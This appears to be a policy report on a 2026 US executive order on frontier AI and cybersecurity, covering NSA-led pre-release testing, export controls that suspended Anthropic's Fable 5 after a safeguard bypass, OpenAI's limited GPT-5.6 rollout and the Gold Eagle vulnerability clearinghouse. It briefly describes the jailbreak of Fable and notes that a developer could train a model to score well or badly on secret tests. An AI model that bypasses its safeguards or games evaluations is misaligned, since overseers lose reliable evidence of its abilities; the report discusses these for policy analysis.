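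In the next reported step, on 3 December, the task force's leaders and the companies agreed on deadlines for four central goals of the September agreement. The companies are to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Control standards and board reviews have dates in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The deadlines make it easier for outsiders to see whether a company has kept its word, but they add no penalty if it hasn't. The 120 days, counted from the adoption of the charter, end in mid-February 2027.

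### Which agencies gained and lost influence

| Body | June order | NSPM-11 | Since October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Leads the clearinghouse; helps to design the cyber test and the access process | Helps with a joint AI security strategy | Its secretary belongs to the task force |
| NSA | Its director decides which models count as covered frontier models | Forms partnerships with developers; co-writes the security strategy and testing methods | An under secretary from its parent department is building the incident-reporting system |
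| CISA | Issues directives; helps operators get defensive tools; helps to design the test | Not named, though its parent department is | Reportedly absent from the task force |
| NIST, the home of CAISI | Consulted on the test and the access process | Not mentioned | Its parent department manages model reviews |
| National Cyber Director | Consulted on most of the cyber measures | Reviews the security strategy before publication | Co-leads work on the September agreement |
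| Director of National Intelligence | No role | Co-leads several projects; directs intelligence on foreign AI | Chairs the task force |

Treasury's larger role is the most surprising change. Horizon's guide attributes much of it to Secretary Bessent, who called in the heads of the largest banks on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. He described the model's abilities as a "step function change" and reportedly pressed for faster action on infrastructure well beyond finance. The department has long coordinated security among banks, but it has much less experience with water utilities or volunteer programmers. In June, little public information was available about which of its offices would do the new work. Because Treasury's role depends so heavily on Bessent's interest, it may shrink under the next secretary.

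The NSA director now makes the final decision on which models are covered, but must consult other officials, including the heads of CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director.

CAISI's position is harder to judge. Before the June order, Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the government assess early versions of their models, with CAISI leading the evaluations, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The order then reduced NIST to a body that others consult, and Horizon noted reports that some evaluation work might be moving to the NSA. By October, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) was citing sources who described a voluntary review process, managed within the Commerce Department, that had already handled top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Commerce evidently kept more of the practical work than one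 would expect from the June order, and CAISI is the part of the department with the experience to do it.

CISA had substantial duties under the June order, but it was "nowhere to be seen" in the new task force, according to Geller (2026) in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. Its absence may not affect its daily operations, since the June duties still stand. But Trump said the task force would coordinate the government's dealings with critical infrastructure organisations, which CISA ordinarily handles. The agency has also lost about a third of its staff in a year, so it is less able to press its views.

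Personal alliances explain some of these shifts better than the formal structure does. According to Curi, Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, worked behind the scenes for some oversight. Michael and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, are warier of anything that might slow developers down. Michael is now designing the reporting system, the part of the task force's work that most resembles oversight.

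### The case for joint handling

Supporters of joint handling can make four arguments. The skill that finds software flaws also helps people exploit them, so the government cannot plan for AI's benefits to defenders separately from its dangers. AI developers have information that defenders need. The cybersecurity agencies already have legal powers and contacts with industry that a new AI agency would take years to acquire. Finally, the administration opposes AI regulation but is willing to act on security, so joint handling is the way to get something done in 2026.

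The claim about skills holds up well. Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate abilities, but both improve as models get better at programming, and defenders use exploits too. No one can build a model that is strong for defenders but useless to attackers. This is a good reason for the people who test models' cyber abilities to work closely with the people who organise repairs. The argument doesn't extend to the rest of AI policy, because a model's effects on hiring or on children have nothing to do with exploits.

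There is also good evidence that defenders need information that developers have. Anthropic could see the 2025 espionage campaign from the inside, and in 2026 it knew of thousands of possible flaws before the software's maintainers did. The government can offer classified intelligence about attackers in return, and NSPM-11 envisages such an exchange. But a developer's head start does not last. Klare cites a warning from Michael Sulmeyer, a former assistant secretary of defence, that China may be closer to its own Mythos than many American policymakers hope. When other models catch up, no single developer will have all the information defenders need.

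The government can get the information it needs without placing model testing in a cybersecurity agency. The Biden administration did so by requiring companies to report test results to the Commerce Department. The current system relies on companies to share information voluntarily, and the task force's warning about "delayed notification" suggests that its leaders do not fully trust this arrangement.

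The argument is weakest on existing powers. Channels for sharing warnings exist, but CISA's binding directives apply only to civilian federal agencies, and both the June order and NSPM-11 depend on companies cooperating voluntarily. Goodwin points out that the 2015 information-sharing law had repeatedly lapsed and been renewed for short periods. As of spring 2026, it was due to expire again on 30 September. Treasury's role outside finance is new, so it is hardly an existing channel. The government's strongest powers here are criminal prosecution, purchasing and export controls. Prosecution applies to attackers, and purchasing affects companies that want federal contracts. Only export controls directly affect a developer that sells to private customers, and they cover only its foreign sales.

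The political claim accurately describes this administration. In the order, Trump refused to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" but also set up a process for testing commercial models. Even this voluntary process was hard to get through, as Sacks reportedly intervened to delay an earlier version. A general AI safety bill is unlikely to have fared better in the same White House.

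Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office and helps lead the task force, gives a less tactical reason for avoiding new law. He told Curi that the worst approach would be to base rules on "a static set of knowledge", because they would soon have unintended consequences. The cyber tests described earlier partly support him, since the UK's AI Security Institute expected its hardest test to last much longer than it did. A rule tied to that test would already be out of date. But Congress could pass a lasting requirement to test new models and let an agency update the tests, so the speed of AI progress is mainly an argument against writing technical details into statutes.

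Kupor and other officials also believe that outside audits and reports to company boards can rival traditional oversight, because they have serious consequences under securities law. Those consequences may give directors a reason to heed an auditor's warning. But securities law mainly protects investors, not outside victims such as a hospital attacked with the company's model.

### What a focus on security leaves out

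A government that acts on AI through cybersecurity will tend to notice the harms that cybersecurity officials are trained to look for. The test in the June order measures only cyber ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a dangerous biological virus would fall below the threshold. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, expects biology to have its own "Mythos moment" soon, although Horizon notes that many people are sceptical. If he is right, the government would need different experts, many of whom work at the Energy Department's national laboratories. The June order gives those laboratories no role.

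The administration has partly answered this objection by including biosecurity in the report that the task force commissioned in October, and CAISI's mandate also covers biology. But for cyber risk, the government went much further than a report from science advisers. It set up a test with a threshold and an official who decides when a model has crossed it.

The objection about civil rights is harder to answer. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. The memorandum does forbid unlawful surveillance, and Klare treats this as a real restraint that earlier Trump directives lacked. But the memorandum makes commanders and agency heads responsible for their own compliance while ordering them to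 adopt AI faster.

The June documents do not address discrimination, workplace surveillance or similar harms from private companies' use of AI. Defenders of joint handling can reply that a cybersecurity order does not stop anyone else from dealing with those problems. It may even help communities with few resources. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) notes that the order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among its intended beneficiaries. The defenders' reply is less convincing because the administration is also asking Congress to override the dozens of AI laws that states have passed. In its March framework, the administration proposed replacing them with a "minimally burdensome national standard".

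Secrecy is another drawback. Security agencies classify much of what they do, and the government's cyber test is classified too. On 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework for reviewing frontier models and argued that the government should develop it openly (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The government has good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to do well or badly on them and an attacker could learn which abilities worry the NSA. But publishing the review procedure, including which companies take part, how long a review lasts and who makes the decision, would reveal nothing useful to a hacker. Without such facts, neither Congress nor the operators who depend on the reviews can judge whether they work.

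### Whether an intelligence agency should judge commercial models

The NSA is an obvious choice to judge cyber ability. It has some of the government's best technical specialists, it knows from its intelligence work what foreign attackers can do, and it can run tests using classified methods.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It breaks into foreign systems as well as protecting American ones, and its director also commands the military's cyber forces. An unknown flaw in widely used software is useful to spies until someone repairs it. An agency with early access to a powerful model could use the model in its own operations, while its role as evaluator calls for sharing what it finds. There is no public evidence that the NSA has misused its position in this way. But foreign customers may trust an American model less if an intelligence agency has examined it first, and because the NSA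 works in secret, it can't easily reassure them.

OpenAI and others in the industry have argued for a civilian evaluator and for keeping CAISI in a central role. CAISI already has agreements with the leading developers and has evaluated foreign models such as DeepSeek V4. Its remit includes biology, and it can publish more of its work than the NSA can. Developers have an interest in this choice, since a body that depends on voluntary agreements may be reluctant to offend the companies that sign them. But the NSA would have the same problem under the present order, because participation there is also voluntary.

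The UK's experience suggests that a civilian body can do the technical work. The UK's AI Security Institute, which built the Zero Energy range, belongs to a civilian ministry and publishes its results. But a civilian body would find it harder to supply secret intelligence about what real attackers can already do, which the government needs to decide how much a new model would add to the danger.

The two kinds of agency can divide the work. According to Horizon, the NSA's AI Security Center already cooperates with CAISI on evaluations. CAISI could receive the models, run most of the tests and publish what it safely can, while the NSA could contribute classified tests and intelligence. The national laboratories could add expertise on biological and chemical dangers. Trump's order allows most of this, because it tells the lead agencies to consult NIST and work with others, but it would have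 to change before a civilian official could make the final decision on which models are dangerous enough to count.

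## Early government access to new models, and how voluntary it is

In section 3 of Executive Order 14409, President Trump invited developers to let the government examine their most capable models before other organisations get them. He called the arrangement voluntary. Ten days after he signed the order, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two models that customers were already using. The department relied on export controls rather than section 3, but every developer considering the invitation now knows that officials can force such a cutoff.

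### The process in section 3

Trump's order required Treasury, the NSA and CISA to prepare a classified test of cyber ability and choose a threshold within 60 days, by 1 August. A model that passes the threshold is a covered frontier model. The order includes no score or list of skills, so a developer training a model that looks unusually good at breaking into computers can't tell from the text whether it is covered.

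The developer can make a request even while the model is in development, and the NSA director decides on it after consulting other officials. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves the choice to the agencies.

If the model counts as covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". A developer that offered only two days would still be within the terms. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before the public does, so the public could wait much longer than a month. The developer and the government choose the partners together to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, so they might include a bank or a power company.

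| Step | What agencies must do | What a developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Classified test | Build and maintain it, and set the threshold | Receive the results, if agencies share them |
| Decision on a model | The NSA director decides, after consulting others | Ask for a decision |
| Early access | Design terms that protect the developer's secrets and limit how officials use the model | Provide the model for up to 30 days |
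| Trusted partners | Design a way to choose them jointly | Help to choose them |

Developers can decline to take part without breaking any rule or facing a penalty under the order. The order also gives officials no power to delay a release because of what they find. A developer that disagrees with the NSA director cannot rely on the order in court, because Trump stated that it creates no enforceable rights.

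The final clause of section 3, on mandatory licences and permits, only prevents officials from using that section as the legal basis for a licence. They can still use another law, and a general clause at the end of the order preserves agencies' existing powers.

### How the May draft differed

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May but called it off hours beforehand. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two texts and found two notable differences, both in section 3. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before the partners received it. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, and Trump settled on 30. He also had the lead agencies consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST, whereas the draft had them consult the director directly.

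The shorter review matters commercially because a 90-day review would have used up more than 40% of a lead like the seven months that Epoch AI estimated for Claude Mythos Preview, before the first partners had the model. A month is probably long enough to measure a model's cyber ability, since GPT-6.2 Astra typically took over the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network in under a day. A hospital would need much longer than a month to prepare for attackers with a similar model.

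Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the revised order "a minor win for the tech industry" but thought it was otherwise much the same as the draft. He said the fear that a voluntary system would later become mandatory remained.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House said that the framework for testing and early access was finished. It did not release the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It also would not disclose who had seen the text (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It did invite AI companies to review the framework (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework*), so developers may know terms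 that the public does not.

Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information. The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) or by 13 October. On that date, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to the text, or whether a participating developer could still share its models with foreign governments. The last question matters to the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests American models. The framework apparently remained unpublished in early December.

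Participation looks broad, since the Commerce Department had reviewed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by October. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in late June the White House was urging Meta to submit its models too. Meta signed the White House's joint commitment in September, which is a separate agreement. It is unclear which models, if any, the NSA director has designated as covered.

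### What would make cooperation voluntary

The simplest test of whether a company's cooperation is voluntary is what happens if it refuses. The company has a free choice if refusing leaves it no worse off than before the request. It is compelled if a law punishes refusal. Some companies fall in between, because they have no legal duty to agree but have good reason to fear that officials will use some other power against them.

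Judged by its text alone, section 3 is voluntary, because a developer that declines to take part misses out on a benefit but suffers no penalty. The newsletter writer hightechir argues in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the section's incentives amount to coercion. The government helps to choose the trusted partners, so taking part becomes a competitive advantage, and a developer can find out whether its model is covered only by engaging with officials. These are real inducements, but a developer can also choose its own early customers, as Anthropic did in April with Project Glasswing, and can release a model without learning the NSA's view of it.

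What happened in the weeks after Trump signed the order makes the practice harder to judge.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for foreign access; Anthropic suspends both models for everyone |
| 26 June | Commerce lets listed organisations use Mythos 5; OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request |
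| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both Anthropic models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

### The export controls on Anthropic

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, like the later 5.2 versions, were the same model with different safeguards. The public could buy Fable 5, but only a small number of defenders in Project Glasswing had access to Mythos 5. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards.

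On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in writing that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The restriction applied to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

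*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents the two sides' differing accounts of the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the bypass could make Fable work as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

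Anthropic later gave the same material to other models, and several less capable ones found the same flaws. Every model it tried could reproduce the single exploit in Amazon's report, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders also argued in an open letter that Fable was not uniquely dangerous. The government disclosed no specific threat. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better argument about this bypass.

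Officials may still have been right to worry. Anthropic itself expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. Officials who hear of a small bypass may have little time to find out whether it leads to a larger one.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, with which Commerce privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly about chip sales to China, but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that it was also the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

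Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in a set of countries that includes Russia and China. Yet the letter applied equally to people from other countries with no military or intelligence role, such as Canadian tourists. He also cited a statute that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

The main legal difficulty is the meaning of "export". Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. This rule fits an employee who handles the model's weights, but it fits a customer much less well, because a customer who questions Fable never sees the weights or the source code. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it explained that the mere ability to access technology is not a release (Harvard Law Review's *Is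 Access to Fable an Export?*). In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered it.

Commerce could answer that a foreign rival can question a model many times and train its own model on the replies, which comes closer to taking the technology itself. Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that some individual answers, such as those that help someone develop attack software, count as controlled technology. This would justify blocking those answers more easily than blocking the whole model for every foreigner. Rozenshtein considers the department's authority plausible at first sight, while the Harvard essay calls it "novel and uncertain". The essay makes the stronger case about ordinary users. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted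 the controls.

### The terms on which access returned

The government restored access in stages. Lutnick first let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and to the foreign employees of Anthropic and the approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

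By the time Commerce lifted the rest of the controls, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The new filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If so, the government's specialists thought well of the safeguards that were in place when Commerce imposed the controls.

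Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to future models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would assign staff to work alongside the government's testers and set aside computing power for their research. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* adds that, according to Lutnick, Anthropic had agreed to report malicious activity and to keep Mythos 5 to approved American organisations.

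Some of these promises continued work that Anthropic had been doing with the government for almost two years. The promises are formally voluntary, but Anthropic negotiated them while a binding order kept its best products off the market and while it was preparing to go public. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that investors would have had to consider the risk that the government would switch off the company's models again.

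Before Commerce issued its order, officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted. An anonymous senior official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Officials may have acted because they feared the bypass, rather than to punish Anthropic, but the order came soon after the company refused.

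### OpenAI's limited release

Later in June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. This was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed and began with a small group of customers. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the company sent customers' names to the government and officials gave feedback.

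OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the limited launch as "bad news". The company argued that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders, among others (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)). OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as below its "Critical" level of cyber risk. CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, and the public release followed in July.

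A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies" (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)). Section 3 indeed did not require OpenAI to wait, and there is no public evidence that anyone threatened the company. But OpenAI had good reason to fear the consequences of refusing, because the request came while Commerce was still keeping Anthropic's models off the market. OpenAI changed its launch in a way that it openly disliked.

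The official's answer also matters for accountability. Officials influenced who received GPT-5.6 and when. If an early customer had misused it, the administration could have said the release was OpenAI's decision, and OpenAI could have cited the government's part in choosing the customers.

President Biden's reporting rule was compulsory, but it never required a company to delay a product. Under President Trump's voluntary approach, two companies' best models were unavailable on the open market within a month.

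### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

The Pentagon had already pressured Anthropic by declaring it a supply-chain risk, a label that officials usually apply to foreign adversaries. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*).

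The designation concerns military purchasing and has no formal link to model testing. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth linked the two disputes when he celebrated the export controls as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. Other developers could reasonably conclude that a quarrel with one department might affect how another treats them.

### Companies that decline

In July the Congressional Research Service warned that a voluntary process could leave gaps if major developers stayed out, if the agencies defined covered models too narrowly or if the reviews were too short. It added that developers might hesitate to take part because officials might ask searching questions about how they built and tested their models, and because the government's collection of sensitive model details could attract hackers.

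Defenders of the process can point to the companies that have joined. According to the hightechir newsletter, the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, predicted that American developers would probably take part, if only to prevent stricter regulation later. That prediction has held up well for the best-known companies. It is less reliable for a new American developer with little to lose, and a Chinese company that releases open-weight models has little reason to accept the invitation. Commerce could make Anthropic withdraw Fable because the model ran on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, nobody could have recalled the model in the same way.

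Some bills in Congress would make testing compulsory, which could extend it to every American developer but would not necessarily make them candid. The Atlantic Council article warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if what they disclose can lead to enforcement. Amazon's report on Fable shows how this could happen. Researchers found a weakness, the government learned of it, and the model was unavailable three days after launch.

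### A secret threshold

The Atlantic Council article proposes keeping some technical details of the NSA's test classified while publishing the criteria that can expose a company to restrictions. Companies need to know those criteria to plan for them. Defenders of secrecy can reply that a developer is free to ask about its own model before release, and that a published threshold might encourage companies to stop just below it. This reply is reasonable for a company with staff in Washington and a good relationship with the administration, but less helpful to one deciding whether to approach the government at all.

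But publishing the threshold would not have resolved the argument over Fable, because Section 3 calls for a test of a model's cyber abilities and does not mention its safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same underlying abilities, and Commerce acted because it thought Fable's safeguards had failed. Resolving the argument would have required a standard for judging how serious such a failure is.

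Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. They propose to score a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how much work an attacker needs to do to use it;
- how easily other people could find it.

Amazon's technique would score low on the first point if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. The companies would benefit from a lenient scale, so a government evaluator would need to check their scores. But a shared scale would at least have given Anthropic and Commerce something specific to argue about.

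### Pressure without published rules

Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls the government's use of older powers "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, describes it as informal licensing "with no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, where Conner works, argues that a president could use this discretion to favour a company in which the president's family had invested, or to give one political party early access to a model before an election.

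Conner presents these abuses as hypothetical, and there is no evidence that either has happened. Conner also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Trump's officials could also say in their defense that the controls lasted less than three weeks and that the public got GPT-5.6 within two weeks of its limited launch. A government that finds a dangerous model on sale needs some way to act quickly.

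Anthropic agrees with that last point. On the day it received the letter, the company repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute with a fair and transparent process. The Atlantic Council article suggests that such a process might require officials to make a written finding of broad and continuing harm, send it to congressional committees within 48 hours, and renew the order with new evidence after 30 days or let it lapse. Commerce could still have acted on 12 June under these rules, but it would have had to show Congress its evidence before most of the negotiations took place. The objection to the government's conduct is therefore much stronger on procedure than on whether it should have such a power at all.

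### Models that stay inside the company

Early government access starts 30 days before a model's planned release to partners. A developer can use a model internally for months before planning any release, and incidents like the Hugging Face break-in can happen during that time.

Section 3 addresses this stage only in part, by letting a developer ask whether a model still in development is covered. An early answer could prompt the developer to guard the model better. The companies that signed the White House's September commitment also agreed to adopt internal controls to monitor their models, though Duball describes that arrangement as self-regulation. The June export controls restricted one kind of internal use by barring Anthropic's foreign employees from the two models. Rozenshtein observes that such a rule can shut out some of the researchers a company needs to fix the problem.

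Some limits on the government's role at this stage are sensible, because developers train many experimental versions of a model and an agency could not usefully examine all of them. But under section 3, a developer could run even its most capable model internally for a year without triggering the order's invitation to give the government access.

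## Finding and repairing software flaws through a federal clearinghouse

Section 2 of Executive Order 14409 deals with the software flaws that existing AI models are already finding. In it, President Trump told agencies to strengthen their own systems, help small operators and set up a clearinghouse, an office that gathers reports of flaws, checks them and helps patches reach the people who need them. The administration launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July 2026. Companies join voluntarily, and the officials who run it cannot require them to repair anything.

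### What section 2 requires

The firmest instructions in Executive Order 14409 apply to the government's own computers. Trump gave the Pentagon, CISA and the committee that oversees national security systems 30 days to act to defend military, civilian and classified networks. In Binding Operational Directive 26-04, CISA told civilian agencies to prioritise flaws by real-world risk. *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agency also decided to end its weekly bulletin of new vulnerabilities on 28 September.

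Under section 2, CISA is to make it easier for state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". A rural hospital might therefore use a model before the public can. But Trump did not promise to pay for the model or for anyone to operate it, and he made the whole order subject to the money Congress provides.

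The only grant provision in section 2 required the Office of Management and Budget to check whether existing grant programmes could support applicants developing AI that detects vulnerabilities. AI has already made detection much cheaper, so money for repairs would probably have done more good. Section 2 sets aside no money for the volunteers who write patches or the hospitals that install them.

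### How Gold Eagle works

Treasury houses the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Its staff are meant to keep participants from duplicating each other's software scans, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which repairs are most urgent and help distribute patches. A senior White House official said engineers from industry and government would work on the fixes together.

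Much of the work depends on an older system, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE). VINCE is a website where the person who found a flaw, the software maker and a neutral coordinator can discuss it privately. The CERT Coordination Center, part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, built and runs it. The centre has coordinated reports of flaws since 1988 and moved the work from email to VINCE in 2020, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). CISA was already using VINCE for its own disclosure programme.

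Officials initially presented VINCE as the way to submit flaws to Gold Eagle, and Cybersecurity Dive reported in July that anyone could use VINCE to do so. In later descriptions, Gold Eagle comes first. It takes in large numbers of AI-generated reports, removes duplicates and sends selected ones to VINCE. CISA advises people with a traditional report to keep using VINCE, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

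In its launch statement, the White House (2026) credited open-source partners and infrastructure companies with helping to build the system but did not name them. Anthropic has said it will take part. The administration also did not say which agency would run daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

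Gold Eagle joins several existing efforts. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives publicly known flaws standard numbers so that everyone can tell which flaw a warning refers to. AI tools have flooded the programme with new entries and sharply reduced the quality of its data, according to American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'*. In September CISA published a plan to improve the data. Experts were sceptical, partly because CISA had not released the baseline measurements needed to judge progress (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*).

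Three private efforts also started within weeks of Gold Eagle. The Linux Foundation's Akrites coordinates the disclosure of flaws in open-source software, with support from Anthropic and Microsoft. The security company Chainguard set up Athena with partners including Cisco and JPMorgan Chase to organise findings. IBM and Red Hat sell fixes through Lightwell.

### One flaw, from discovery to a hospital

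Suppose two volunteers maintain an open-source library (ready-made code that other programs can use) that unpacks compressed files. A software company has built it into the patient-records program it sells to hospitals, including a rural one with a single IT worker. An AI developer has a model examine the library, and the model finds that a specially made file could let an attacker run commands on the hospital's server.

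A human reviewer reproduces the attack to confirm the flaw is real. The developer can then write to the volunteers directly or send the finding to Gold Eagle, which may pass it to VINCE. According to Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026), CISA's disclosure team checks that a flaw is new, opens a case, puts the finder in touch with the software maker and asks the maker to confirm the claim. After the volunteers write a patch, the records company still has to put the repaired library into its own program, test the program and send the update to customers. The hospital isn't protected until its IT worker installs that update, which has to be done without cutting doctors off from their patients' records.

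| Step | Who acts | Who pays | Is anyone obliged to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | AI developer | AI developer | No |
| Confirm it | Reviewers hired by the developer, or Gold Eagle's staff | The developer or taxpayers | The order requires the government to run a clearinghouse, but not to check every report |
| Report it | AI developer, perhaps with a VINCE analyst | The developer and taxpayers | No; the usual 90-day deadline for a fix is only a convention |
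| Patch the library | The two volunteers | The volunteers, with their time | No |
| Update the records program | Records company | The company, and customers through its prices | Not under the order; its contracts may require it |
| Install the update | Hospital's IT worker | Hospital | Not under the order; health-privacy rules require general safeguards for patient data |

CISA's binding directives apply to a hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs, because the department is a civilian federal agency. CISA can only advise a private hospital, even one that runs the same software and faces the same attackers.

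Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an open-source security library used by billions of devices, and wrote an exploit that would let an attacker impersonate a bank's website. The flaw now has a patch, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws*. The patch protects only devices that receive the new version of the library.

### Where repairs get stuck

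The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's work on open-source software. The table gives totals up to 2 November 2026 from the company's disclosure dashboard.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Flagged by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
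| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them, up from about 6% in May. Fixes have grown faster than reports since then, but the number of reported flaws without a known fix has still tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Some of these reports are recent, and maintainers may have fixed some flaws without Anthropic noticing.

The first delay comes before maintainers receive a report. Outside firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the possible flaws, and Anthropic says it has not yet reported many confirmed ones because it lacks the capacity. It sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without the firms' review, in some cases because maintainers asked for unreviewed findings. Between October and November, Anthropic's total of reported flaws fell because the company found that many duplicated its other findings (Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026)). If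 a single company has trouble with duplicates, a shared service for removing them could be useful.

The next delay comes from maintainers' limited time. Anthropic's reports went to 680 projects, an average of seven or eight each, and Anthropic is only one source. Much of the rest is junk that people produce with AI, which is a much bigger problem for open-source projects than for large organisations such as Microsoft, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). A volunteer has to read a report before learning that it is worthless. Anthropic now considers a project's existing workload when it contacts maintainers, so part of the delay is deliberate.

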